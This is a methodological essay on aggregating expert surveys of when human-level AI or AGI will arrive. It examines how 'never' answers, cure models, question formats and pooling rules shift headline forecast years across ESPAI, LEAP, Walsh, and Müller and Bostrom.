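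*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) is probably the closest match to AI timelines in forecasting distance, since its projections ran for months. Four to nine teams submitted projections in each round. Howerton and colleagues found that averaging probabilities after dropping the highest and lowest values beat both the plain average and the median of the quantiles. The individual teams were badly overconfident. Their 95% ranges for weekly cases typically contained the true number only 40% of the time, compared with 79% for the trimmed average.

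Hora and colleagues also showed theoretically that the median is better calibrated than the average curve when the experts are independent and well calibrated. AI researchers read the same papers, so they are hardly independent. We also have some reason to doubt their calibration, because the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance differed by 17 years between the two randomly assigned question formats. If many individual curves are too narrow, the evidence on overconfident forecasters is more relevant, and it favors averaging probabilities.

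The success of trimming is harder to carry over to AI timelines. Dropping the highest and lowest probability in each year would remove the fifth panelist entirely. The remaining average would reach 50% after about 32 years and 80% after about 82, then continue to 100%. In a forecast of next month's deaths, the most extreme curve is often a modeling error, and every forecaster knows there will be some number of deaths. None of these tests included an outcome that might never happen, so they can't show whether discarding the people who expect that outcome makes a forecast better or worse.

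## Can the chance of never be estimated separately from the date?

A person who answers "never" is mainly giving an opinion about whether HLMI will arrive, while a person who answers "2060" is mainly giving an opinion about when. A model with two parts keeps these opinions apart:

P(T ≤ t) = c × F(t)

Here c is the chance that HLMI ever arrives, and F(t) is the chance that it arrives by time t, given that it arrives at some point. F(t) rises to 100% over time, so the person's cumulative curve, c × F(t), levels off at c. The chance of never is 1 − c.

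The overall 50% year is when F reaches 0.5/c, which is 71% if c is 70%. If c is below 50%, there is no overall 50% year, although F still has one.

### A model from cancer research

Statisticians call this a cure model. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952). *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) describes how Boag came to it. In records from several English cancer centers, the survival times of patients who died of the disease followed a log-normal curve quite well. But Boag reasoned that if most patients in a sample had been treated early, many would still be alive and free of symptoms ten years later, and it would be sensible to conclude that the treatment had permanently cured some of them. So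 he took data on 121 women with breast cancer and fitted a log-normal curve with part of its probability at infinity, to represent the cured patients.

If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the statistician knows only that death from the disease hasn't happened yet, and calls the observation censored. The patient could die of the disease a month later, or could be cured and never die of it. *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) defines a cured patient's time of death from the disease as infinite. Both patients look the same in the data, because a cured patient's record always ends in censoring.

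A ticked "never" box is therefore a stronger statement than a censored observation, because it covers all future dates, which no patient's record can do. A fixed-years question, by contrast, does censor a respondent's opinion. If someone gives HLMI a 39% chance within 50 years and the question stops there, the other 61% includes both arrival after year 50 and no arrival at all. An analyst who counted the whole 61% as "never" would make the same mistake as a doctor who declared every survivor of a short study cured. Silva-Resende and colleagues warn that short studies often overestimate the share of cured patients for this reason.

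In medicine, a cure model estimates c from many patients, some of whom die and some of whom don't, but HLMI will arrive once or not at all. In a survey, c is one person's degree of belief, and the only data about it are the numbers that person entered.

### One respondent, four curves

Suppose a respondent in the fixed-years format answers 20%, 30% and 39% for 10, 20 and 50 years. The probability rises by 10 points in the second decade but by only 9 points over the next three decades, so it seems to be leveling off. The curve 0.4 × (1 − 2^(−t/10)) fits these answers well:

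- In year 10, it gives 0.4 × 1/2 = 20%.
- In year 20, it gives 0.4 × 3/4 = 30%.
- In year 50, it gives 0.4 × 31/32 = 38.75%.

On this reading, the person thinks HLMI will probably never arrive, but that if it does, there is a 50% chance it will do so within 10 years.

An ordinary gamma curve can't level off at 40%. The gamma curve with the smallest squared error has a shape of about 0.39 and a scale of about 700 years. It gives 21%, 28% and 40% for the three years in the question, then keeps climbing and passes 50% after about 95 years.

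The curve with the ceiling fits better, but this is weak evidence that the person has a ceiling in mind. The gamma curve misses each answer by 2 percentage points or less, and people who write 20% and 30% are probably rounding by more than that. Other shapes for F also match the answers, with quite different ceilings. One is the Pareto distribution F(t) = 1 − (3.8/t)^0.415, which starts at year 3.8 and has a long tail of late dates.

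| Shape of F | Ceiling | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 200 | Year 1,000 | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 40% | 20% | 30% | 39% | 40% | 40% | never |
| Log-normal | 43% | 20% | 30% | 39% | 43% | 43% | never |
| Pareto | 60% | 20% | 30% | 39% | 48% | 54% | about 280 |
| Gamma | 100% | 21% | 28% | 40% | 64% | 94% | about 95 |

The first three curves match to the nearest percentage point in every year respondents were asked about. But the first two never reach 50%, while the third reaches it in about 280 years. The chance of never is 60% on the first curve and 40% on the third.

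The main objection to estimating c from fixed-years answers is that three early points can't distinguish "never" from "very late" unless the analyst assumes a shape for F, and that assumption then largely determines the result. For example, an analyst could spread the first curve's missing 60% over the next hundred thousand years, and the curve would reach 100% while still giving 20%, 30% and 39% at the three early points.

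### How long is long enough?

Cancer researchers have the same problem. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a cure model can be "identifiable", meaning that only one set of values fits. In the first sense, the complete survival curve determines both the share of patients who are cured and the survival curve of the rest. Models that use common distributions for the uncured patients, such as the Weibull, gamma and log-normal, are identifiable in this sense. The second sense concerns the data researchers can collect, and it requires a study long enough for every uncured patient to have had the event. Otherwise, patients who still haven't had the event when last observed late in the study could belong to either group.

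Maller and colleagues describe how a study can be too short to estimate the cured share precisely. If the curve is still rising when the data end, it is difficult to tell a population with some cured patients from one in which everybody eventually has the event, because very different cured shares fit the data almost equally well.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with a leukemia trial that followed patients for about 7.3 years. The full data end with a flat stretch of over a year in which no events occur. The flat stretch disappears when they cut the data off after one year.

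The time needed depends on the disease. Maller and colleagues cite a study of American cancer records in which the threshold for calling survivors cured ranged from 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer to 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer. Researchers can find such thresholds because they have records of how late the disease kills. Nobody has comparable records for HLMI, so nobody can say whether 50 years is long enough for a respondent's curve to have leveled off.

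A numerical check has the same weakness. Selukar and Othus, whose method the tutorial covers, divide the survival rate of uncured patients at the end of a study by the survival rate of all patients. They recommend a cure model only if this ratio is below 0.05. For the respondent above, the ratio is 0.03125/0.6125, or about 0.051, with the exponential curve, which almost passes, but about 0.56 with the Pareto curve, far above the limit. Both curves match all three answers, so the result of the check depends mostly on which curve is chosen.

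Even with good data, estimates of the cured share can be imprecise. Maller and colleagues estimate that 30% of the women in Boag's data were cured, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. They used data on 121 patients, including one who died about ten years after diagnosis. A survey respondent supplies three numbers, and the model c × F(t) usually has three unknowns (the ceiling and two for the shape of F), so no data remain to test the fit.

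Pooling the answers first doesn't solve the problem. If each person's curve is cᵢ × Fᵢ(t), the average curve levels off at the average of the cᵢ, so in principle an analyst could estimate that average directly. But ESPAI's average answers show little sign of leveling off. For FAOL they were 6%, 12% and 25% for years 10, 20 and 50, and at least two very different curves come within one percentage point of all three:

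- 0.45 × (1 − 2^(−t/44)) has a ceiling of 45% and never reaches 50%.
- A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.9 and a scale of 197 years climbs to 100% and reaches 50% after about 130 years.

The averages for HLMI, at 18%, 35% and 55% for years 10, 20 and 40, are no more helpful. Maller and colleagues review Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom's correction for short studies. It assumes a long tail like the Pareto's and can extrapolate a ceiling from three points, each at twice the time of the one before. For these averages, it gives a negative ceiling, which is impossible. The formula works only if the curve rises less with each doubling, but this one rises by 17 points and then by 20.

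### What the "never" boxes do establish

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the dates a person gave and the "never" boxes they ticked limit that person's chance of never to a range, whatever the shape of their curve. Averaging the lowest chance that fits each person's answers, and then the highest, gives lower and upper limits for the group's average.

| Where the person ticked "never" | Respondents | Lowest chance of never | Highest chance of never |
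|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 142 | 0% | 10% |
| 90% mark only | 21 | 10% | 50% |
| 50% and 90% marks | 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All three marks | 2 | 90% | 100% |
| Average of all 170 | 170 | 3.8% | 18.4% |

The average chance of never therefore lies between about 4% and 18%. This assumes that all 170 people answered at every mark and that nobody ticked "never" at one mark and gave a date at a higher one. The range also counts dates after 5000 as "never", since the form had no other option for them.

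The average curve for this survey must therefore level off between 82% and 96%. It reaches 50% and 80%, but it may never reach 90%, even though the median of the published dates at the 90% mark was 2075.

More than half the width of the range comes from the 142 people who ticked nothing, because the form didn't distinguish a 0% chance of never from a 10% chance. If a fourth question had asked about the 99% mark and all 142 had given a date there too, the upper limit would have dropped from 18% to about 11%.

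The same reasoning applies to ESPAI, where the two question formats give very different ranges for the average chance of never. In the fixed-years format, the average chance of FAOL within 50 years was 25%, so the average chance of never could be anything from zero to 75%. In the fixed-probabilities format, nearly everyone gave a date for the 90% mark. If the estimate of about four "never" answers among 390 people is right, the average chance of never is between about 1% and 11%. An analyst who wants to estimate c without assuming a curve therefore learns far more from people who supply dates.

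That upper limit holds only if respondents meant their dates literally. A respondent may enter 10,000 years for the 90% mark because the form has no "never" box. The limit would then put their chance of never at no more than 10%, when they may have meant something much closer to 100%.

### Asking for the chance and the date separately

A more direct method is to ask for c. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that came close to doing so. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls the same people repeatedly. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", who predicted very accurately in earlier geopolitical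 forecasting tournaments.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year panelists expected this to happen, if it happens. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

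| | Chance before 2100 (median) | 25% year, if before 2100 | 50% year, if before 2100 | 75% year, if before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | not stated | 2047 | not stated |

The years are conditional forecasts. To convert them into an overall forecast, suppose one forecaster held all the experts' median views. That forecaster would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. With the superforecasters' medians, it gives 40% by 2047.

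The expert forecaster's overall 50% year is the year in which the conditional curve reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% reached in 2050 and the 75% reached in 2065, so a straight line between those points puts it at about 2057. The correction of seven years is modest because 80% is fairly high. It would be much larger for a forecaster with more doubt, even with exactly the same conditional dates:

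| Chance before 2100 | Point needed on the conditional curve | Overall 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 56% | about 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | about 2057 |
| 70% | 71% | about 2063 |
| 50% | 100% | about 2100 |
| 40% | not possible | none before 2100 |

Summaries of such a result can easily drop the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's text states clearly that the median forecast of 2050 assumes arrival before 2100, but the heading above it gives the year without that condition. A reader who sees only the heading would take 2050 as the year by which the overall chance of arrival reaches 50%, but the combined medians imply a chance below 50% by then.

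### Why each person's answers should be multiplied first

The figures of 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057 are approximate, because there may be no panelist who holds both median views. The correct procedure is to multiply each person's chance of arrival by that person's conditional curve, then pool the resulting curves. Multiplying the medians pools the answers first, which can give a different result.

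Two invented panels of three people show how much the order can matter. The panels have the same three chances of arrival before 2100 (100%, 80% and 30%) and the same three conditional chances of arrival by 2050 (90%, 50% and 10%), but pair them differently.

| | Panel A: before 2100 | Panel A: by 2050, if before 2100 | Panel A: overall by 2050 | Panel B: before 2100 | Panel B: by 2050, if before 2100 | Panel B: overall by 2050 |
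|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Second person | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Third person | 30% | 10% | 3% | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 50% | 27% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | 44% | 70% | 50% | 26% |

In panel A, the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest. Multiplying the medians gives the correct median for the overall forecasts, 40%, because the three people are in the same order on both questions. In panel B, the doubter thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, perhaps expecting current methods either to succeed within a few decades or to reach a permanent limit. The median of the overall forecasts is then only 27%. Both panels have the same published medians, 80% and 50%, so someone who saw only those couldn't tell the panels apart.

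For the average curve, the two-part model still works after pooling if the analyst weights the conditional curves. In symbols,

(1/n) Σ cᵢFᵢ(t) = c̄ × [Σ cᵢFᵢ(t) / Σ cᵢ],

where c̄ is the average of the cᵢ. The expression in brackets is the pooled conditional curve, in which a person who gives AGI a 90% chance counts three times as much as one who gives it 30%. An ordinary median of the conditional years gives both people equal weight. A person who answers 0% to the first question has no weight in the pooled conditional curve, which makes sense because the second question asks that person to assume something they consider impossible. They still lower c̄, so their doubt remains in the overall forecast.

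### What the other 20% contains

In the panel's question, c is the chance of arrival before 2100 rather than at any time. The remaining 20% combines "later than 2100" with "never". The year 2100 is a cutoff, like the end of a medical study, but it is much later than the 40- or 50-year cutoffs in ESPAI's fixed-years questions.

The 20% also includes futures in which AGI exists but most panelists don't agree that it does. LEAP had trouble with a similar question in an early survey, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios in 2030. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, but changed the wording after a reader objected, in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The 2026 question does ask for a probability, but the event is still a majority opinion among panelists.

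How the 20% divides between "later than 2100" and "never" doesn't affect the overall 50% year, because 2057 is well before 2100. It does affect a 90% year, because the combined forecast can reach 90% in some later century only if at least half of the 20% belongs to "later than 2100". The institute could estimate the split by also asking how likely AGI is to arrive eventually if it hasn't arrived by 2100. Someone who answered 80% for arrival by 2100 and 25% for this second question would be giving AGI a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% chance of ever arriving and a 15% chance of never arriving.

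## Can headline years from different surveys be compared?

The headline years from LEAP, ESPAI, and Müller and Bostrom's survey are different statistics. The LEAP experts' median year for AGI, 2050, is a median of conditional forecasts. The HLMI year from ESPAI's 2023 round, 2047, is when an average of fitted curves reaches 50%. Müller and Bostrom's year, 2040, is the median of the dates that remained after "never" answers were left out.

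Surveys also differ in whom they ask. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI, the earliest from 1972, and reported their own 2019 survey of authors from two machine learning conferences. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) put Müller and Bostrom's question to 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news site.

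| Survey | Question | Way to answer "never" | Treatment of "never" | Pooling | Headline 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | fixed-probabilities | tick box | left out | median answer | 2040 |
| Etzioni (2016) | one choice from four | listed option | reported as its own category | none | none (most chose "more than 25 years") |
| Walsh (2017) | fixed-probabilities, with a list of dates | listed option | not stated | median answer, interpolated | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
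| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | both formats | not stated in the main text | not stated in the main text | curve with the median shape and median scale | 2060 |
| ESPAI (2023) | both formats | typed word | entered as 100 million years | average curve | 2047 (HLMI), 2116 (FAOL) |
| LEAP (2026) | chance before 2100, then the year if so | a low chance | kept in the chance, absent from the year | median answers | 2050, if before 2100 |

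No two of these surveys combine the same question format, rule for "never" and pooling rule.

### A median between the dates on a list

For each probability, Walsh's respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". He found the median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. For example, if 40% of respondents had chosen 2050 or earlier and 63% had chosen 2075 or earlier, a straight line between those points would cross 50% in 2061. That is the median he reports for AI experts.

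He doesn't say how many people chose "never" or whether the total includes them. In the invented example, suppose 4% chose it, about the same share as in Müller and Bostrom's survey at the 50% mark. Leaving them out raises the two shares to 42% and 66%, and the line crosses 50% in 2059. So whether they are counted probably changes the 50% year by about two years.

For the 90% mark, Walsh gives medians of 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for robotics experts, although the last date on his list was 2100. Fewer than half of the experts can have chosen 2100 or earlier, so the middle answer was "after 2100" or "never". To get a year, he must have assigned a date to "after 2100" or extrapolated past the end of the list, and he doesn't say which.

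Suppose 46% chose 2100 or earlier, 40% chose "after 2100" and 14% chose "never". If the "after 2100" answers are spread evenly between 2100 and 2200, the median is 2110. If they are spread evenly between 2100 and 2500, the median is 2140. A median normally doesn't depend on how late the latest answers are, but this one does because it falls inside a category with no upper limit.

### A pooled curve that belongs to nobody

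Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, as in ESPAI. They then defined the pooled curve using the median of everyone's shape parameters and the median of everyone's scale parameters. They cite evidence that this method makes forecasts more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. They also suspect that their pooled curve is so steep partly because a gamma curve always climbs to 100%.

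The median shape and the median scale can come from different people, which affects "never" answers in an odd way. If three people's curves all have a scale of 10 years, with shapes of 1, 2 and 4, their 50% years are 7, 17 and 37 years away. The pooled curve is the same as the middle person's, with a 50% year 17 years away.

Adding the skeptic described earlier, who answered "never" at the 50% and 90% marks, makes the pooled forecast earlier. That skeptic's fitted curve had a shape of about 0.13 and a scale of billions of years. Including it leaves the median scale at 10 but lowers the median shape from 2 to 1.5, which brings the pooled 50% year forward to 12 years away.

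The example is contrived, because real respondents don't share one scale. When scales vary, the skeptic's very large scale raises the median scale. This makes the pooled year later and may cancel or outweigh the effect of the smaller shape. Also, in a survey of 289 people, one such answer moves each median by only half a rank. Still, it isn't safe to assume that "never" answers push this kind of headline year later.

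### Two "medians" that measure different things

Grace and colleagues worried that the respondents to their 2016 ESPAI survey, all authors at two machine learning conferences, might not represent AI researchers in general. As a check, they compared their median of 2057 with the medians of 2061 and 2065 from Walsh's survey, whose question they called "almost identical" to theirs. Because the years were so close, they concluded that their result would also hold for experts outside machine learning.

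A footnote calls the gap a "difference in medians", but only Walsh's figures are median answers. The figure from Grace and colleagues is a point on their average curve. That figure is also uncertain by a few years, because the abstract gives a 50% chance of HLMI in 45 years, which is 2061 when counted from 2016, and they don't explain the 2057 date.

| | Grace and colleagues | Walsh |
|---|---|---|
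| Milestone | every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | most professions, at least as well as a typical human |
| Question | half supplied years, half supplied percentages | everyone chose from a list of dates |
| "Never" | no listed option, treatment not stated | listed option, treatment not stated |
| 50% figure | 50% year of the average curve | median answer |
| Result | 2057 or 2061 | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |

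The most awkward difference between the surveys is how they define the milestone. In their supplement, Grace and colleagues explain that they made Müller and Bostrom's definition more demanding, and that surveys with a less demanding definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier forecasts. Walsh used the less demanding definition, so by that reasoning his experts should have named earlier years than Grace's did, but they didn't.

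The difference in question format supports the same conclusion. A regression in the same supplement found that, in the 2016 data, people who supplied years gave forecasts about 29% shorter than people who supplied percentages. If 45 years is roughly midway between the two groups, those who supplied years forecast about 37 years, or 2053. Their task most resembled that of Walsh's experts, who put an easier milestone at 2061.

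Using median answers for both surveys might add back a few years. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median typed answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, compared with 17 on the pooled curve for the same format. If the gap was similar in 2016, the like-for-like figure would be about 2056. "Never" answers have a smaller effect than any of these differences. They probably account for about two years in Walsh's figure and, if people typed "never" as rarely in 2016 as they seem to have in 2023, almost nothing in ESPAI's.

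So the two surveys don't show two groups of experts agreeing about the same event. Grace and colleagues also claim that the gap between the surveys is small compared with the disagreement within their own sample, and the surveys do support this weaker claim. Respondents in that sample who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America, so even an eight-year gap between the surveys would be small in comparison.

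### When the treatment of "never" decides the comparison

Walsh's own comparison, with Müller and Bostrom's survey, is much better matched. Both surveys used the same definition of HLMI and the same three probabilities, and both reported medians. Walsh expected his respondents to be more cautious because so many of the earlier survey's respondents came from AGI conferences. His AI experts' median year was 21 years later at the 50% mark (2061 against 2040) and 34 years later at the 90% mark (2109 against 2075).

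Counting the excluded "never" answers as late would move the earlier medians to an estimated 2042 at the 50% mark and 2102 at the 90% mark. If Walsh kept "never" answers in his totals, both sets of medians would then count them, and the gap would be 19 years at the 50% mark, which hardly changes his conclusion, but only 7 years at the 90% mark. If he also left them out, the published gap of 34 years at the 90% mark stands.

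A single missing sentence about data handling therefore determines whether his AI experts were a generation more cautious about near-certainty or barely more cautious at all. (The unexplained date for "after 2100" makes the 2109 itself doubtful, so even the 7 is soft.)

### "Never" beside the other effects

At the 50% mark, the treatment of "never" is one of the smaller reasons why headline years differ.

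| What differs | Comparison | Difference in the 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | HLMI and FAOL, ESPAI 2023 | 69 years |
| Region of study | Asia and North America, HLMI, ESPAI 2016 | 44 years |
| Expertise | AI experts and news readers, Walsh | 22 years |
| Question format | years supplied and percentages supplied, HLMI, ESPAI 2023 | 17 years |
| Pooling | average curve and median parameters, HLMI, ESPAI 2016 | 3 years |
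| "Never" | left out and counted as late, Müller and Bostrom | about 2 years |
| Code and data cleaning | two analyses of HLMI, ESPAI 2022 | 1 year |

This order holds only for the 50% year, and only where few people answer "never". At the 90% mark, leaving out "never" probably moved Müller and Bostrom's median by more than the 17-year gap between question formats. In ESPAI, the few typed "never" answers for HLMI shift the 50% year by less than a month near 2047, but the rows of zeros for FAOL could, in the extreme case, shift it by 15 years or far more.

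The 69-year gap between the two milestones is hard to justify from the definitions. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to economic deployment, which it treats as a requirement for FAOL. But the survey defines FAOL only by when machines "could be built" to do each job, so a respondent who followed the definition would ignore how long employers take to adopt them. Portfolio reports that the survey team finds the size of the gap unclear and thinks definitions and wording may explain part of it.

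Anyone who quotes a single ESPAI year has chosen one of these milestones, and Adamczewski found that the HLMI figures have received far more coverage than the FAOL ones. At the 50% mark in these surveys, the choice of milestone is likely to change the reported year more than any treatment of "never" answers would.

Zhang and colleagues also found the question-format effect seen in ESPAI's 2016 and 2023 rounds. They report that people who supplied years gave forecasts "57% shorter" in 2019, but they seem to have misread their own regression. The coefficient is −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years, and e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so the forecasts were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 1% to 49% shorter for 2016 and 17% to 61% shorter for 2019, so the two estimates aren't good evidence that the effect has grown.

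A forecast's rank among the answers can depend heavily on whether people were asked for percentages or years. In 2023, the median answer among people who gave percentages was a 50% chance of automating a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Adamczewski found that the same forecast was at the 85th percentile among people who gave years, making it one of the latest.

Part of the apparent trend in headline years may also come from a change in question format rather than a change in respondents' views. Zhang and colleagues observe that most group forecasts used to fall between 2035 and 2050, and that they have moved later since 2016, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. But Grace and colleagues note that recent surveys before theirs had asked for years, and they added a second group who gave percentages. On the rough calculation above, adding this group alone moved their 2016 result from about 37 years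 to 45.

Two surveys can be matched more closely when their raw answers are available. ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI is seven years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. But the median answer among ESPAI respondents who supplied years was 20 years, or 2043, and counting the "never" answers in the older survey as late moves its 2040 to about 2042. These adjustments shrink the gap from seven years to about one. The definitions still differ. The earlier group expected to wait about 30 years for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, while a decade later another group expected to wait 20 years for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply.

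### ESPAI over time

Repeated rounds of one survey avoid many of these problems. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 50% years below come from the published results, with the 2016 figures converted from years ahead to calendar years.

| Round | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
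|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Portfolio describes the forecast time until HLMI as falling from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the first and last rounds, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier.

The HLMI date hardly moved for the first six years. Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019, within this period, and pooled the 2016 answers again with their own method. This gave 2058 for the 2016 survey and 2060 for the 2019 survey, which they describe as stability. But the 2019 survey used an easier milestone. It asked about machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 definition covered every task. The similar years could therefore conceal a shift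 towards later forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey again, using the original definition, and their 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. This is the only comparison here that follows the same people, so differences in who replied can't explain the change. But with only 49 people, the change wasn't statistically significant.

The largest drop in the HLMI date came between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues later revised their code and data cleaning, which moved the 2022 figure from 2059 to 2060. Portfolio still uses 2059, so its series shows a drop of 12 years instead of 13. The team also changed the number it substitutes for "never", but this made little difference because so few people typed "never".

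The best evidence that the answers themselves changed is the 12.5-year fall in the trimmed mean, which doesn't depend on fitted curves or "never" answers. It is close to the 14-year fall in the pooled distance to HLMI, so data handling can't be the main cause. This doesn't prove that individual researchers changed their minds. The 2023 round had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, and a different mix of people can produce a different year even if nobody's opinion has changed. The 44-year gap between regions in 2016 shows how much the mix could matter.

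Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% year moved 26 years later for FAOL and one year earlier for HLMI. The pooled FAOL curve is so flat around the 50% point that a small change in the answers, or in the curves fitted to rows of zeros, can move its 50% year by decades, so the FAOL shift is weak evidence of growing doubt about automation. The HLMI curve is steeper where it crosses 50%, which makes its 50% year a better guide to changes of opinion.

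### The 2024 round

AI Impacts published its own account of the December 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Neither the paper's announcement nor Portfolio's article explains how the team coded "never" answers or pooled the curves, so a change of method could explain part of the five-year fall.

Adamczewski's preferred settings barely changed the separate 50% years for 2023, so switching to them might explain a shift of a year or two in the headline year, but probably not five. A new rule for typed "never" answers would matter even less for HLMI if those answers were as rare as in 2023. If the team had added a "never" box, more people would probably have answered "never", and the forecast would have moved later.

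Selection is harder to judge. Portfolio reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and that 2,052 replied. The team then discarded almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio doesn't mention whether earlier rounds had a similar step.

The team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey samples. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, their growing absence would make the survey understate how far opinion has moved. On balance, a real change in the answers is the most likely explanation for most of the fall, but the evidence is weaker than for 2023, where a test on the typed years supports that explanation.

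ESPAI's 2042 and LEAP's 2050 appeared within months of each other, so a reader in late 2026 may well compare them. They are eight years apart, but LEAP's year is conditional on arrival before 2100 and ESPAI's isn't. Using LEAP's overall 50% year, about 2057, widens the gap to 15 years. The probability of "never, or after 2100" accounts for almost half of that gap. The rest could come from the two definitions, the two groups of experts, or the 16 months between the surveys.
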